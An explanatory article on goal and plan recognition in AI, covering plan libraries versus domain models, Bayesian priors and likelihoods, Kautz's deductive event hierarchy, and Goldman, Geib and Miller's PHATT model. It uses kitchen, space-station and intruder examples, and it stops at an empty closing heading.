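# Plan libraries, planners and the static observer in goal and plan recognition

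## What a goal recognizer is given and what it must infer

Goal recognition is the problem of using some of an agent's actions to infer what it is trying to achieve. Plan recognition also requires inferring the steps the agent intends to take to get there. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on both since the late 1970s, mostly for machines that must respond to people or programs without being told their intentions. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, mention a user interface that suggests the next command and an intrusion detection system that infers an attacker's goal and then picks countermeasures.

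For example, a woman is in the kitchen while her flatmate sits in the next room. She is the *actor*, the agent whose goal is in question, and he is the *observer*, who infers it. He thinks she is making tea, making instant coffee or filling a hot-water bottle. These are the candidate goals. He hears a kettle filling at the tap and, some time later, water going into a cup. He does not hear the switch on the kettle or whatever she put in the cup. He therefore has an *observation sequence* that contains some of her actions, in order, with gaps.

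The usual formal definition has the same parts. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal recognition problem as a description of the domain, an initial state, a finite set of candidate goals and an ordered sequence of observed actions. If the actor's full plan has m actions and the observer observes k of them, the observation percentage is 100·k/m. The flatmate heard two of the four actions, so his observation percentage is 50%. The missing actions can fall anywhere in the plan, and he has no information about them.

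A missing observation is different from a false one. In *What's the Context?* (2021), a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognizers, Masters and Vered use "noise" only for observations of things that never happened, such as a cup the flatmate wrongly thought he heard. They complain that other researchers also use the word for real but inefficient behaviour, so a reader may believe a system handles both when it handles only one.

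### What counts as an answer

The recognizer's answer can be a set of goals, a ranking or a probability distribution. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) gives an example in which an agent starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and one to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the answer is the set {I, K}. The common test counts such a set as correct if it contains the true goal. A recognizer could always pass that test by returning every candidate, so Gusmão and colleagues also report how many goals each system returned.

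A distribution carries more information, and it can be wrong in more ways. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026), which describes a system that infers where a person, vehicle or robot is heading, gives the example of a pedestrian partway through an intersection with four exits. The path so far fits two of them. A good observer gives both a substantial probability at that point. An observer that has already put nearly all its probability on one exit has made a mistake, even if the pedestrian later takes that exit.

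The terms "goal recognition" and "plan recognition" have been used inconsistently. In 1978, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson defined the task as inferring the actor's goal and also organizing the observed actions "in terms of a plan structure" that shows which action serves which subgoal. CLAIR Lab's *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026) quote that definition and list three problems that have since shared one name. The third is activity recognition, which labels raw sensor data, for example by turning a microphone signal into "fills kettle". Goal recognizers usually take these labels as given.

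The practical difference between plan recognition and goal recognition is clearest when something goes wrong. In the baking example from Mirsky and Gal's *SLIM* (2017), a plan recognizer that has inferred how a cook is making a chocolate cake might help with the next step or prevent a failure. A goal recognizer could only change its label from baking the cake to failing to bake it. The extra detail takes more computation, because many cakes begin with flour and sugar and a plan recognizer may have to keep a separate hypothesis for each. Masters and Vered caution that Ramírez and Geffner's "Plan Recognition as Planning" (2009), which launched the planner-based approach, is about recognizing goals, despite its title.

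### One task, written as a library and as a domain model

To infer goals from sounds, the flatmate has to know something about how people make tea. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes two prevalent ways of giving a program that kind of knowledge.

The older way is a *plan library*, a stored description of the ways to achieve each goal. Ramírez and Geffner treat a library as an AND/OR graph. Its leaves are actions, an OR node is a task that someone can do in more than one way, and an AND node is a method, all of whose parts have to happen. The graph may also fix which parts come first. For tea:

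```
TEA
└─ method (all parts; HEAT and add-bag before pour-cup)
   ├─ HEAT  (one of two methods)
   │   ├─ fill-kettle, then boil-kettle
   │   └─ fill-pan, then boil-pan
   ├─ add-bag
   └─ pour-cup
```

Someone from the planning community would call this a *hierarchical task network* (HTN): abstract tasks in capitals, and methods that break them into subtasks until only executable actions remain. Someone who works on parsing would write the same tree as a *plan grammar*, here with the other two goals added:

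```
TEA    → HEAT, add-bag, pour-cup       1 before 3, 2 before 3
COFFEE → HEAT, add-coffee, pour-cup    1 before 3, 2 before 3
BOTTLE → HEAT, pour-bottle             1 before 2
HEAT   → fill-kettle, boil-kettle      1 before 2    p = 0.9
HEAT   → fill-pan, boil-pan            1 before 2    p = 0.1
```

In the grammar, OR nodes become the symbols on the left side of rules, methods become the rules, and recognizing a plan means parsing a string of actions. This layout follows Mirsky and Gal, who give each rule ordering constraints and a probability p that the actor uses it. They point out that, unlike full HTNs, their rules omit the preconditions and effects of actions. For example, the grammar does not record that boiling a kettle makes water hot.

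A *domain model* describes the possible states and actions but contains no plans. The classic notation is STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is taken, and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. Each action also has a cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Cost |
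|---|---|---|---|---|
| fill-kettle | none | kettle-full | none | 1 |
| boil-kettle | kettle-full | water-hot | none | 1 |
| fill-pan | none | pan-full | none | 1 |
| boil-pan | pan-full | water-hot | none | 1 |
| add-bag | none | bag-in-cup | none | 1 |
| add-coffee | none | coffee-in-cup | none | 1 |
| pour-cup | water-hot | cup-full | water-hot | 1 |
| pour-bottle | water-hot | bottle-full | water-hot | 1 |

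None of the facts is true at the start. The goal for tea is to make bag-in-cup and cup-full true, the goal for coffee is to make coffee-in-cup and cup-full true, and the goal for the hot-water bottle is to make bottle-full true. A planner, a program that searches for action sequences leading from a state to a goal, finds the actions that achieve each one.

The two descriptions are not equivalent. The domain model allows eight optimal plans for tea, each of cost 4, because there are two ways to heat the water and four points at which the bag can go in. The library yields only four, at least on Ramírez and Geffner's reading, where one subtask finishes before the next begins. It omits plans in which the bag goes in between filling the kettle and boiling it, or after the water, as many people make tea. A designer who always puts the bag in first could write this library without noticing the omissions.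 Albrecht and Stone list such omissions as a drawback of libraries in general, along with the tedium of writing them. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) makes the stronger claim that the designer has to encode the space of all possible plans beforehand, for every agent. It also acknowledges that matching against a library is computationally efficient.

The domain model has the opposite problem and admits far too many plans. She could boil both the kettle and the pan and still end up with tea. The sounds the flatmate heard would even fit a plan to fill a hot-water bottle, in which she pours a cup first and then boils the kettle again. The library has no such plan, so a parser would drop the bottle as a goal or suppose that she had two goals at once. A planner finds the plan, and the only reason to doubt it is its cost of 5, compared with 3 for filling the bottle directly.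 Meneguzzi and Pereira, in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (2021), make the general point that a goal may have infinitely many plans once irrelevant actions are allowed, so methods that filter goals by generating plans have to assume that the actor behaves optimally. The designer of a library has already excluded such plans by choosing which methods to write down. The two forms are not entirely separate, since Ramírez and Geffner show how to translate a library into a STRIPS problem that a planner can solve.

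Both forms require someone to list the candidate goals. If the woman is rinsing a stained cup with boiling water and that goal isn't on the list, every answer the flatmate can give is wrong.

### Priors and likelihoods

Most recognizers that return probabilities use Bayes' rule. For a goal G and an observation sequence O,

P(G | O) = P(O | G) · P(G) / P(O).

P(G) is the *prior*, the probability of goal G before any observation. P(O | G) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observations O if G is the goal. P(O) is the same for every goal and only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one, so a goal's posterior probability is proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

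Suppose the flatmate knows that she makes tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and a hot-water bottle 20%. He hears the kettle fill. In the library above, that has probability 0.9 whichever goal she has, so his probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then he hears water go into a cup. The library has no such action for the hot-water bottle, so the likelihood of that goal falls to zero. Tea scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and coffee 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which rescale to 0.625 and 0.375. The sounds have not helped him tell tea from coffee, so the ratio between them is still five to three, as it was in the prior.

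What he doesn't hear can matter too. If he would hear the lid of the coffee jar half the time, while a tea bag makes no sound, then hearing nothing halves the score for coffee, and tea rises to about 0.77. This is *negative evidence*, and it depends on the observer knowing what he could have perceived.

The result in a case like this one depends heavily on the prior, but the field has made little use of it. In their survey, Meneguzzi and Pereira found that virtually no approach used an informative prior. Researchers assumed that all goals were equally probable, which leaves tea and coffee tied in the kitchen example. They link this assumption to a vulnerability to deception. Masters and Vered find that even when papers state the assumption, it is often unclear whether a system supports unequal priors, and whether it updates priors after each observation or keeps them fixed. Those two procedures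 can give different results. Some more recent work does use explicit priors. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), which is about choosing actions that others can interpret easily, models the observer as a recognizer with a stated prior over goals.

Likelihoods are harder to obtain. A library can supply them through its rule probabilities, if the designer has a basis for setting them. With a domain model, they normally come from the assumption that the actor prefers low-cost plans, so actions that make sense only as part of a high-cost plan count against a goal. Masters and Vered note that some authors call an actor "rational" only if she always takes the lowest-cost plan, while others require only that she care about cost. Under either definition, the costs are normally the observer's own estimates. If the actor dislikes using the kettle, her sensible use of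 the pan will look wasteful to the observer.

### What the actor knows and what the observer can do

Researchers classify recognition problems by whether the actor knows about the observer and how the actor responds. In *keyhole recognition*, the actor is unaware of the observer, or at least unaffected. In *intended recognition*, the actor knows about the observer and tries to make the goal clear. In *deceptive recognition*, which Meneguzzi and Pereira call obstructed, the actor knows and tries to prevent a correct inference.

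Albrecht and Stone credit the distinction between keyhole and intended recognition to Cohen and colleagues in 1981. That group worked on question answering, and in *Beyond question answering*, Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) wanted systems to recognize the unstated plans of their users, who addressed the machine directly. Most later methods nevertheless assume the keyhole case, which is convenient because the observer can take each action at face value.

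A deceptive actor can hide actions, as attackers do in the network security system by Geib and Goldman described in *Models of Intervention*. The actor can also plant misleading actions. If the woman is finishing the last of the coffee, she might rattle the tea tin. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) treats deception as manipulating what an opponent perceives, and uses a goal recognizer to model the opponent. Masters and Vered stress that all three labels describe the observer's assumption about the actor. In the literature on deception, an observer who always assumes the keyhole case is considered naive.

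Whether the observer can act is a separate question from whether the actor responds to being observed. Anschel and Keren combine the two in one assumption. They describe their setting as keyhole, meaning that the actor behaves independently of the observer and that the observer takes no action to influence the actor or the environment. The flatmate in his chair meets both conditions. But he could get up and look into the cup while she is out of the room, which would tell him what she is making without changing her behaviour. Zhang and colleagues study this combination, a keyhole actor with an observer that acts to see more, under the name of active goal recognition. Other actions would take him out of the keyhole case. If he asks her what she is making, she knows that he wants to know. If he hides the tea bags to see whether she looks for them, he has changed her task.

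Recognizers that share all of these definitions can still have little in common, and four questions bring out the differences.

1. **What must the designer supply?** It may be a library, a domain model or a body of recorded behaviour to learn from. The list of candidate goals usually comes on top of that, and sometimes priors and costs do as well.
2. **Where do candidate plans come from?** A recognizer can look them up, build them piece by piece from rules as observations arrive, or call a planner. Some recognizers avoid complete plans altogether.
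3. **How does it weigh them?** Some systems only discard goals that do not fit. Others need numbers, which rest on rule probabilities, on costs or on data.
4. **What may the observer do?** Many systems let it receive observations and nothing else. Where it can move, sense, ask or intervene, it also matters whether it acts purely to learn the goal or has a task of its own to finish.

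## Kautz's event hierarchy and recognition by deduction

Before 1986, researchers mostly built plan recognizers for one domain at a time, such as story understanding or help for computer users. That year Henry Kautz and James Allen published "Generalized Plan Recognition". Goldman, Geib and Miller wrote in 1999 that the article "has framed the discussion of plan recognition ever since" (*A New Model of Plan Recognition*, put online in 2013). Kautz developed the theory in his doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (1987), which Allen supervised, and presented it most fully in a long book chapter, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991).

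Some earlier programs reasoned backwards from actions to plans. If every hunting trip involves getting a gun, a program could adopt the rule that getting a gun "may" mean a hunting trip. Such rules are logically unsound. Kautz complained that they generate huge numbers of possible plans, and that the choice of which rules to apply and when to stop lies outside the theory. Another option was to look for a plan that entails the observations, but even the right plan often doesn't entail them. If the actor walks to the A&P on Franklin Street, a plan to buy food at a supermarket entails going to some supermarket, but not to that particular one, and not on foot. Kautz wanted the observer's conclusions to follow by ordinary deduction from the observations, the library and a set of explicit assumptions.

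### The library as a set of axioms

Kautz uses the word *event* for both actions and plans, and writes the library as an *event hierarchy*, a set of axioms in first-order logic. Some axioms concern abstraction. For example, every event of making spaghetti is also an event of making noodles. Others concern decomposition, and list an event's components and the constraints on them. The components of making a pasta dish, for instance, are making noodles, making sauce and boiling. The noodles must be made before the boiling, and the cook must be in the kitchen. Unlike the tea grammar, decomposition axioms can include preconditions and effects.

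The special type *End* covers events that are not components of any other event. Recognizing a plan means describing the End events that explain the observations. Kautz limits the theory to keyhole recognition of error-free plans by an observer who knows the whole domain.

His smallest example has four End events: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check.

```
GoHiking(x), Hunt(x), RobBank(x) or CashCheck(x)  →  End(x)

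GoHiking(x)   →  GoToWoods(s1(x))
Hunt(x)       →  GetGun(s1(x))  and  GoToWoods(s2(x))
RobBank(x)    →  GetGun(s1(x))  and  GoToBank(s2(x))
CashCheck(x)  →  GoToBank(s1(x))
```

The arrow means "implies". The functions s1 and s2 pick out the steps of a plan, so if x is a robbery, s1(x) is the step of getting the gun for that robbery. The numbers label the steps but do not fix their order.

### From a gun to a bank robbery

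The observer sees someone get a gun and records GetGun(C), where C is that particular event. Under the axioms, hunters and robbers get guns, but someone could also get a gun as part of no plan at all. The observer therefore can't deduce anything about the person's plans, not even that an End event is under way.

Turning the arrows into "if and only if" would not fix this. An observer who has seen both the gun and the trip to the bank would still have to know that both events are steps of the same x before applying a two-way version of the robbery axiom, and that is what they are trying to find out. A broader axiom could make every combination of getting a gun and going to a bank a robbery, but then a hunter who cashes a check on the way to the woods would count as a robber. The observer would also have to see every step of a plan before recognizing it, which would leave nothing to predict.

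Kautz instead assumes that the hierarchy is complete. Any event that is not an End event must be part of some larger event, and the hierarchy must list that relationship. This is a *closed-world assumption*: whatever the library omits does not happen. For the gun it gives:

```
GetGun(x)  →  x is s1 of some Hunt,  or  x is s1 of some RobBank
```

The observer can now deduce that the agent is hunting or robbing a bank. The decomposition axioms also give the other step of each plan, so the observer can predict a trip to the woods or to a bank.

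Then the person goes to the bank, an event D. The matching assumption for banks makes D part of cashing a check or part of a robbery. The two conclusions do not yet imply a robbery, since the person could be hunting and, separately, cashing a check. Kautz therefore adds a simplicity assumption that there are as few End events as the observations allow. A single robbery accounts for both observations, so it follows that the person is committing a robbery.

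1. C belongs to an End event e₁, which is a hunt or a robbery.
2. D belongs to an End event e₂, which is a check-cashing or a robbery.
3. There is only one End event, so e₁ and e₂ are the same.
4. No event is both a hunt and a check-cashing, so this one is a robbery.

Step 4 uses another closed-world assumption, that two event types are disjoint unless one includes the other or the hierarchy lists a type that falls under both. (Kautz's footnote gives hunting and robbery as the pair that must be disjoint, but the proof depends on hunting and cashing a check being disjoint.) For example, pasta dishes and meat dishes count as disjoint only until someone adds meat ravioli to the cookbook. The last group of assumptions makes the listed varieties of a type exhaustive, so a cook making a sauce other than Alfredo or pesto must be making marinara.

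Suppose the observer also knows that the person is not robbing the bank. The gun must then be for hunting, and the trip to the bank must be for cashing a check. These can't be one event, so the assumption of a single End event contradicts the facts. The observer moves to the next assumption in the series, at most two End events, and deduces that the person is both hunting and cashing a check. The added fact has overturned an earlier conclusion, which can't happen in ordinary deduction. It can happen here because the observer chooses the simplicity assumption again whenever a fact is added, taking the strongest one consistent with everything known. No algorithm can always determine whether first-order statements are consistent, so Kautz's program drops an assumption only when it detects a contradiction.

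### Covering models and circumscription

The same theory can also be described in terms of models. In logic, a model is a complete way things could be that makes all the axioms true. The original hierarchy has too many models, including one in which somebody gets a gun and nothing else ever happens. In a *covering model*, every event is either an End event or a component of an End event that "covers" it. If somebody gets a gun, there are essentially two covering models, one that includes a trip to the woods as part of a hunt and another that includes a trip to the bank as part of a robbery.

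After the observer sees the trip to the bank, there are more covering models, because getting the gun and going to the bank can belong to separate plans. For example, one model contains hunting and cashing a check, and another contains hunting and robbing a bank. A bank robbery is the only single End event that covers both observations. The models with the fewest End events are the *minimum covering models*, and the observer may conclude whatever is true in all of them.

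Kautz connects this to *circumscription*, a technique that John McCarthy published in 1980 for formalizing "and nothing else". To circumscribe a predicate is to assume that it applies to as few things as the axioms permit. Kautz argues that three circumscriptions in a row produce the closed-world assumptions. In the last, every event type except End shrinks as far as possible, which leaves End events free to "just happen" while all other events occur only as parts of them. (One direction of the equivalence depends on a general supposition about circumscription that Kautz thought true but had not proved.)

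Circumscription can't produce the preference for the fewest End events, because it prefers one set of events to another only if the first is a proper subset of the second. A single robbery is not a subset of a hunt plus a check, so circumscription can't rank the two, and the observer has to count End events to prefer the robbery.

### Several simplest explanations

When several minimum covering models remain, Kautz's observer concludes what they have in common and leaves the rest as a disjunction. The flatmate in the kitchen, for example, would conclude only "tea or coffee". An observer who sees a cook making noodles can still deduce that the dish is pasta, and predict boiling water, without knowing which pasta dish it is.

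In Kautz's operating-system example, a user can rename a file by copying it and deleting the original, or with a single move command. To modify a file, the user copies it as a backup, edits the original and deletes the backup. The observer sees three commands: copy foo to bar, copy jack to sprat, delete foo. No plan contains two copies, so there are at least two End events. If there are exactly two, the deletion must belong with one of the copies. It can't belong with the copy of jack, because renaming jack would mean deleting jack, and modifying it would mean deleting sprat. The user is then renaming foo to bar, and the system can recommend the move command. The copy of jack could still be part of either renaming or modifying.

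The program builds a compact graph of possible End events for each observation and tries to merge it with the graphs from earlier observations. It also keeps the unmerged versions, because a later action may fit only one of those. With n observations, there can be on the order of 2ⁿ consistent groupings. Kautz suspected that a practical system would need a stronger assumption, for example that each new action continues the most recently active plan it fits. Marc Vilain later recast limited cases of the theory as parsing to study how hard they are to compute.

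Kautz also applied the theory to medical diagnosis, with diseases in place of plans and symptoms in place of actions. Jaundice and pallor each have several possible causes, but hemolytic anemia is the only disease in the example that causes both. Kautz noted that diagnosis differs from plan recognition in that a practical medical system has to generate tests, so one can't assume that it is "passively soaking in information, like a person reading a book". The theory has no means of choosing a test and only explains observations that have already been made.

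### Why the plans are enumerated in advance

The closed-world assumptions make sense only if the designer has listed every relevant type of plan. Kautz acknowledges this, saying that the theory suits domains where the ways of achieving a goal can be enumerated beforehand and the aim is to recognize stereotypical behaviour rather than "truly unique and idiosyncratic behavior". If someone gets a gun to sell it, an observer using the four-plan hierarchy will still deduce a hunt or a robbery.

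Allen's earlier work had already offered an alternative by building new plans through chaining, where an effect of one action supplied a precondition of another. Kautz judged that chaining would be more flexible but would massively enlarge the search, because it would let an observer construct infinitely many plans. He chose to keep the assumption of complete knowledge until researchers could control the combinatorial problem.

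Kautz also doubted the theory's assumption that every act has a purpose, since real people make mistakes and change their minds. A designer could add an End event called Error, which might contain any single action, but that handles only simple cases. He worried too that it may be hard to say where explanation should stop, since "stay alive" might be the only true End event.

### Counting plans and weighing them

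The main objection to the theory, as Goldman and colleagues put it, is that Kautz and Allen ignored differences in the prior probabilities of plans. When the observer sees someone get a gun, the theory does not favor hunting over robbery, even in a town full of hunters where nobody has ever robbed the bank. Kautz conceded that the ability to represent such differences is a major strength of the probabilistic approach. He wrote that his theory was "simply too weak" for domains where the observer needs the most likely plan.

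Even when there is no tie, choosing the explanation with the fewest plans can select a much less likely one. Suppose that on a given day one person in a hundred goes hunting, one in ten cashes a check and one in a hundred thousand robs a bank, with hunting and check-cashing independent. Then one person in a thousand both hunts and cashes a check, a hundred times as many as rob a bank. Kautz's observer still deduces the robbery, because one plan is fewer than two. Counting plans works well when they are all about equally likely. If each of the three had a probability of one in a hundred, the robbery would be a hundred times as probable as hunting and cashing a check together.

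By Goldman and colleagues' account, Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman argued in 1993 that plan recognition is reasoning to the best explanation and should be done with Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference favors simpler explanations when the hypotheses are equally likely, and it can still assign different probabilities to equally complex explanations. Their method uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with a node for each uncertain statement and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) describes a program that uses rules to build the network from a knowledge base, then evaluates it to find the most probable plans.

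Kautz had worried that this would not scale to first-order logic, because a program can't hold an element for every plan when the language describes infinitely many. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (Goldman and Charniak, 2013), a paper from 1990, addresses this problem by building only the part of the network needed for the evidence. Its program, Wimp3, reads a story one word at a time. On reading "Jack went to the liquor-store", Wimp3 adds a node for the store and evaluates the network. Since the evaluation doesn't reject the store hypothesis, the program then adds a node for a plan to buy liquor there. "Went" can also mean "died", but the syntax rules that out here, so the program never adds nodes to explain Jack's death.

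How much an observation should count depends on whether it has anything to do with the plan. Charniak and Goldman (2013), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, written in 1989, compare two short stories about a suicide. In one the man first gets a rope, and in the other there is merely a rope in the closet. Readers suspect a hanging in both, though in real life a rope in a closet would tell an observer almost nothing. The network includes a node for the statement that the rope in the story is the rope the plan requires. Let E be the prior probability of that statement, and P(rope) the prior probability that an arbitrary object is a rope. When both are small, learning that the object is a rope multiplies the probability that the plan involves one by about

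1 + E / P(rope).

If E is far below P(rope), the rope barely changes the probability. If the two are equal, the probability doubles, and larger values of E raise it further. Charniak and Goldman attribute the higher value in stories to the author's choice of what to mention. If the author is k times as likely to mention objects with a role in a plan as other objects, then by Bayes' rule a mentioned object is k times as likely to have such a role.

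Charniak and Goldman wanted to collect statistics for the probabilities in their networks but admitted that "we have no idea how to go about doing this". Evaluating the networks was also too slow for practical use in 1989. The approach still assumed a complete library of plan schemas, so it improved on how Kautz weighed explanations but did not extend the range of plans an observer could recognize.

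In the 1999 paper, Goldman, Geib and Miller identified gaps that Charniak and Goldman's Bayesian version shared with Kautz and Allen's. One was the effect of context on an agent's goals. In their example of an imaginary space station, an astronaut is more likely to want extra power when the crew is preparing a spacewalk. Charniak and Goldman had defined their probabilities over the tree of plans, so there was no simple way to include such an influence.

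Another problem was negative evidence. Opening an access panel and starting a generator are the whole of a plan for making more power, but they are also the first two steps of a plan for making more oxygen. The third step is starting the oxygen generator. An observer who sees the first two steps might consider the goals equally likely. If the astronaut then does other things without starting the oxygen generator, power should become the better explanation. Neither theory allowed this inference. An observer could leave the third step out of the evidence or assert that it would never happen, but could not represent that it had not happened yet. Goldman and colleagues attributed this to treating recognition as a problem that does not evolve over time, and built their own model around how an actor carries out a plan.

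They also knew of no recognizer that properly handled its own actions. If an assistant performs a step for the astronaut and then sees the astronaut continue, it has to remember which changes it made. Charniak and Goldman had deliberately left such matters out. They considered influence diagrams, which extend Bayesian networks with nodes for decisions and their value, but decided they didn't need them because their program was "simply a recognizer" and did not act in the world.

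## PHATT and the weighing of explanations by how plans are carried out

In the model that Goldman and colleagues proposed in 1999, the actor chooses her goals, and a method from the library for each goal, before she does anything. Those choices determine her first *pending set*, which contains the actions with no earlier step still to be done. She picks one and carries it out. That action leaves the set, any action that was waiting only for it joins, and she picks again. The observer reasons backwards from the observed actions, working out which goals and methods could have produced them and how probable it was that they would occur in that order.

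The paper's space-station library has three goals:

```
more power
├─ generate power:  open panel 1, then start generator B
└─ use less power:  open panel 2, then shut off X1 and X2 in either order
more oxygen
├─ generate oxygen: open panel 1, start generator B, start oxygen generator
└─ use less oxygen: open panel 3, then seal the science module
more warmth:        check temperature, then raise thermostat
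```

Suppose an astronaut wants power and warmth, and plans to get the power from the generator. Her pending set is at first {open panel 1, check temperature}. Once she has opened the panel, it is {start generator B, check temperature}. She doesn't have to finish one plan before starting the other, so the model covers interleaved plans without any additions. It treats steps with no fixed order the same way. After panel 2 is open, both shutoffs are pending and either can come next. An ordinary grammar would need a separate rule for each possible order.

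### Three kinds of probability

Besides the library, the designer supplies three kinds of probability:

1. that the actor takes on a given task for its own sake
2. that she chooses a given method for a goal
3. that she picks a given action from the pending set

The first kind serves the same purpose as Kautz's End events, but without strictly separating top-level tasks from others. Goldman and colleagues were working on assistants for industrial control rooms, where operators often glance at a reading when they have nothing else to do. If the designer gives idle glances a fair probability, an observer who sees the astronaut check the temperature need not conclude that she wants to raise it.

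An explanation e is a set of goals with a chosen method for each, and its weight is the product of the three kinds of probability. In the paper's examples the actor is equally likely to pick any pending action, so the weight for a sequence O of n observed actions is

P(e, O) = P(goals) · P(methods | goals) · 1/|S₁| · 1/|S₂| · … · 1/|Sₙ|,

where |Sₜ| is the number of pending actions just before the t-th one. To get the probability of a goal, the observer adds up the weights of all the explanations that include it and divides by the total weight of all explanations.

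A preference for fewer plans usually follows from this arithmetic, whereas Kautz had to add it as an assumption. Each extra goal multiplies the explanation's probability by another prior, which is normally small, and enlarges the pending set. Because the actor chooses all her goals at the outset, the first step of a plan is pending from the beginning, even if she takes it much later. An explanation that adds a goal late must therefore also account for every time she passed over that step. Two common goals can still be more probable than a single rare one.

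### Evidence from a step that has not happened

The model can now handle the case that defeated the earlier theories, in which the astronaut opens panel 1 and starts generator B but not the oxygen generator. Goldman and colleagues give every goal a prior of 0.5 and treat all methods as equally likely. They then let her turn to the temperature:

| Actions seen so far | Probability she wants more power | Probability she wants more oxygen |
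|---|---|---|
| open panel 1, start generator B | 0.6414 | 0.6414 |
| the same, then check temperature | 0.7416 | 0.4832 |
| the same, then raise thermostat | 0.8282 | 0.3128 |

The figures in the first row add up to more than 1 because she may want both. (The probability that she does is about 0.28.)

Two of the explanations show where the divergence comes from. In one, she wants power and warmth, and in the other, she wants oxygen and warmth. She uses the generator in both. Each combination of goals has a prior of 1/8, and choosing the generator contributes a factor of 1/2. Checking the temperature was also pending at each of the first two steps, so each of those picks contributes another factor of 1/2. After two actions, both explanations have a weight of 1/64.

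If she wanted power, that plan is now finished. Only the temperature actions remain, and only one is available at a time, so each has probability 1 and the weight stays at 1/64. If she wanted oxygen, she could also have started the oxygen generator at either step. She had an even chance of choosing it each time and didn't, so the weight falls to 1/128 and then to 1/256. The power explanation now has four times the weight of the oxygen explanation, even though the two actions she took have nothing to do with oxygen. The probabilities in the table change less than this because they also include other explanations, including those in which she wants both power and oxygen.

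How fast the probabilities diverge depends on the assumption that she picks at random. If she always finished one job before starting another, she would have gone straight to the oxygen generator, so a single glance at the temperature would nearly settle whether she wanted oxygen. If she habitually left that step until last, the same glance would be very weak evidence. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform choice is a simplification and suggest, as one alternative, that an action could become more likely the longer it has been pending. The model also doesn't allow for a change of mind. A pending action stays pending until the actor performs it, so if an astronaut gives up on oxygen halfway, the estimated probability that she ever wanted it keeps falling. Geib and Goldman addressed abandoned goals separately in 2003.

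The same weights also help with plans that overlap. If she opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature, she must want warmth, and power and oxygen each have a probability of 0.6603. Kautz's minimal covers would include only one of power and oxygen, because warmth plus one other goal already accounts for both actions, but the model also allows for her wanting all three. It also predicts her next action, with a probability of 0.4748 each for starting generator B and raising the thermostat.

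Context affects the predictions through the priors. In the example, the astronaut wants more power exactly when the crew is preparing a spacewalk, which has a probability of 0.5. An observer who learns that a spacewalk is coming raises the probability that the astronaut will begin by opening panel 1 from 0.2864 to 0.3854. The probability that she will begin with panel 2, which only the power-saving method uses, doubles from 0.1458 to 0.2916.

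### When the observer misses actions

All of this assumes that the observer sees every action. If the astronaut could have started the oxygen generator unseen, the lack of a report would be much weaker evidence against that goal. Geib and Goldman (2001) dropped the assumption in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* to deal with computer intruders, who hide what they do.

Their observer fills the gaps with hypothetical actions. In the library, a hacker who wants to steal data must scan the system, break in, gain full privileges, take the data and delete the logs. A vandal also scans, breaks in and deletes the logs, but alters a web page in between. A third kind of hacker only wants information and needs only the scan. If the observer sees a break-in and later finds the logs deleted, it can infer two unseen actions, the earlier scan and the deletion. If it allows for at most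 three unseen actions, there is room for one more, and the program finds nine sequences that fit. The simplest adds nothing further and is consistent with theft or vandalism. Four contain a second scan, two contain a step towards theft, and two contain the alteration of a web page, so theft and vandalism come out equally likely.

The missing logs matter because effects are often harder to hide than actions. An observed action is also evidence of the earlier steps it depends on, even if those steps were not observed. If the hacker gains full privileges and later alters a web page, no single plan explains both actions, and each of the two plans needs its own unseen scan and break-in. Geib and Goldman could also give each action its own probability of going undetected, since a port scan is far easier to miss than an attack that shuts a machine down.

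The program needs a limit on the number of unseen actions to keep the list of sequences finite, and that limit affects its conclusions. If the limit is two and the only observed action is a break-in, the hacker cannot yet have stolen anything, because stealing is the fourth step. Geib and Goldman proposed replacing the fixed limit with a probability distribution but left that for later. They also assumed that every report is true and in the right order, which they recognized as doubtful when the actor is hostile.

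### Helping without misreading the help

Goldman and colleagues also had to account for the recognizer's own actions, the other gap they had found in earlier work. Suppose an assistant guesses that the astronaut wants oxygen and starts the oxygen generator for her. The generator is now running, as the assistant would expect if its guess were right. If the assistant treated this like any other observation, it would count the result of its own action as evidence for its guess.

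Their solution comes from Judea Pearl's theory of interventions. In a network of causes and effects, intervening on an event means fixing its value and cutting the links from its usual causes, while leaving the links to its effects intact. In the model, therefore, either the actor picks an action from her pending set or the system performs it. If the system performs it, the action gives no information about what was in her set, but it can still enable later actions.

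The paper demonstrates this with two equally likely plans, p and q. Both begin with action a, after which p continues with b and then c, while q continues with d. When the actor performs a, each plan has a probability of 0.6666, again because she may be following both, and b and d are equally likely to come next.

| | Probability of p | Probability of q | Probability that c comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
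| Actor performs a, then b | 1 | 0.3333 | 0.8333 |
| Actor performs a, then the system performs b | 0.6666 | 0.6666 | 0.5 |

If the actor performs b herself, she must be following p, and p also accounts for a, which makes q less likely. If the system performs b, the probability it assigns to p stays at 0.6666. But because b is done, an actor following p can do c next, so c is now as likely as b was before the system acted.

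These interventions are meant to help the actor. The model cannot choose an action for the information it would provide. In this example, performing b would provide none, because seeing c or d next would distinguish the two plans just as well as seeing b or d would have. Goldman and colleagues also point out that their model does not describe the surroundings, so neither the actor nor the system can change them.

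### PHATT, step by step

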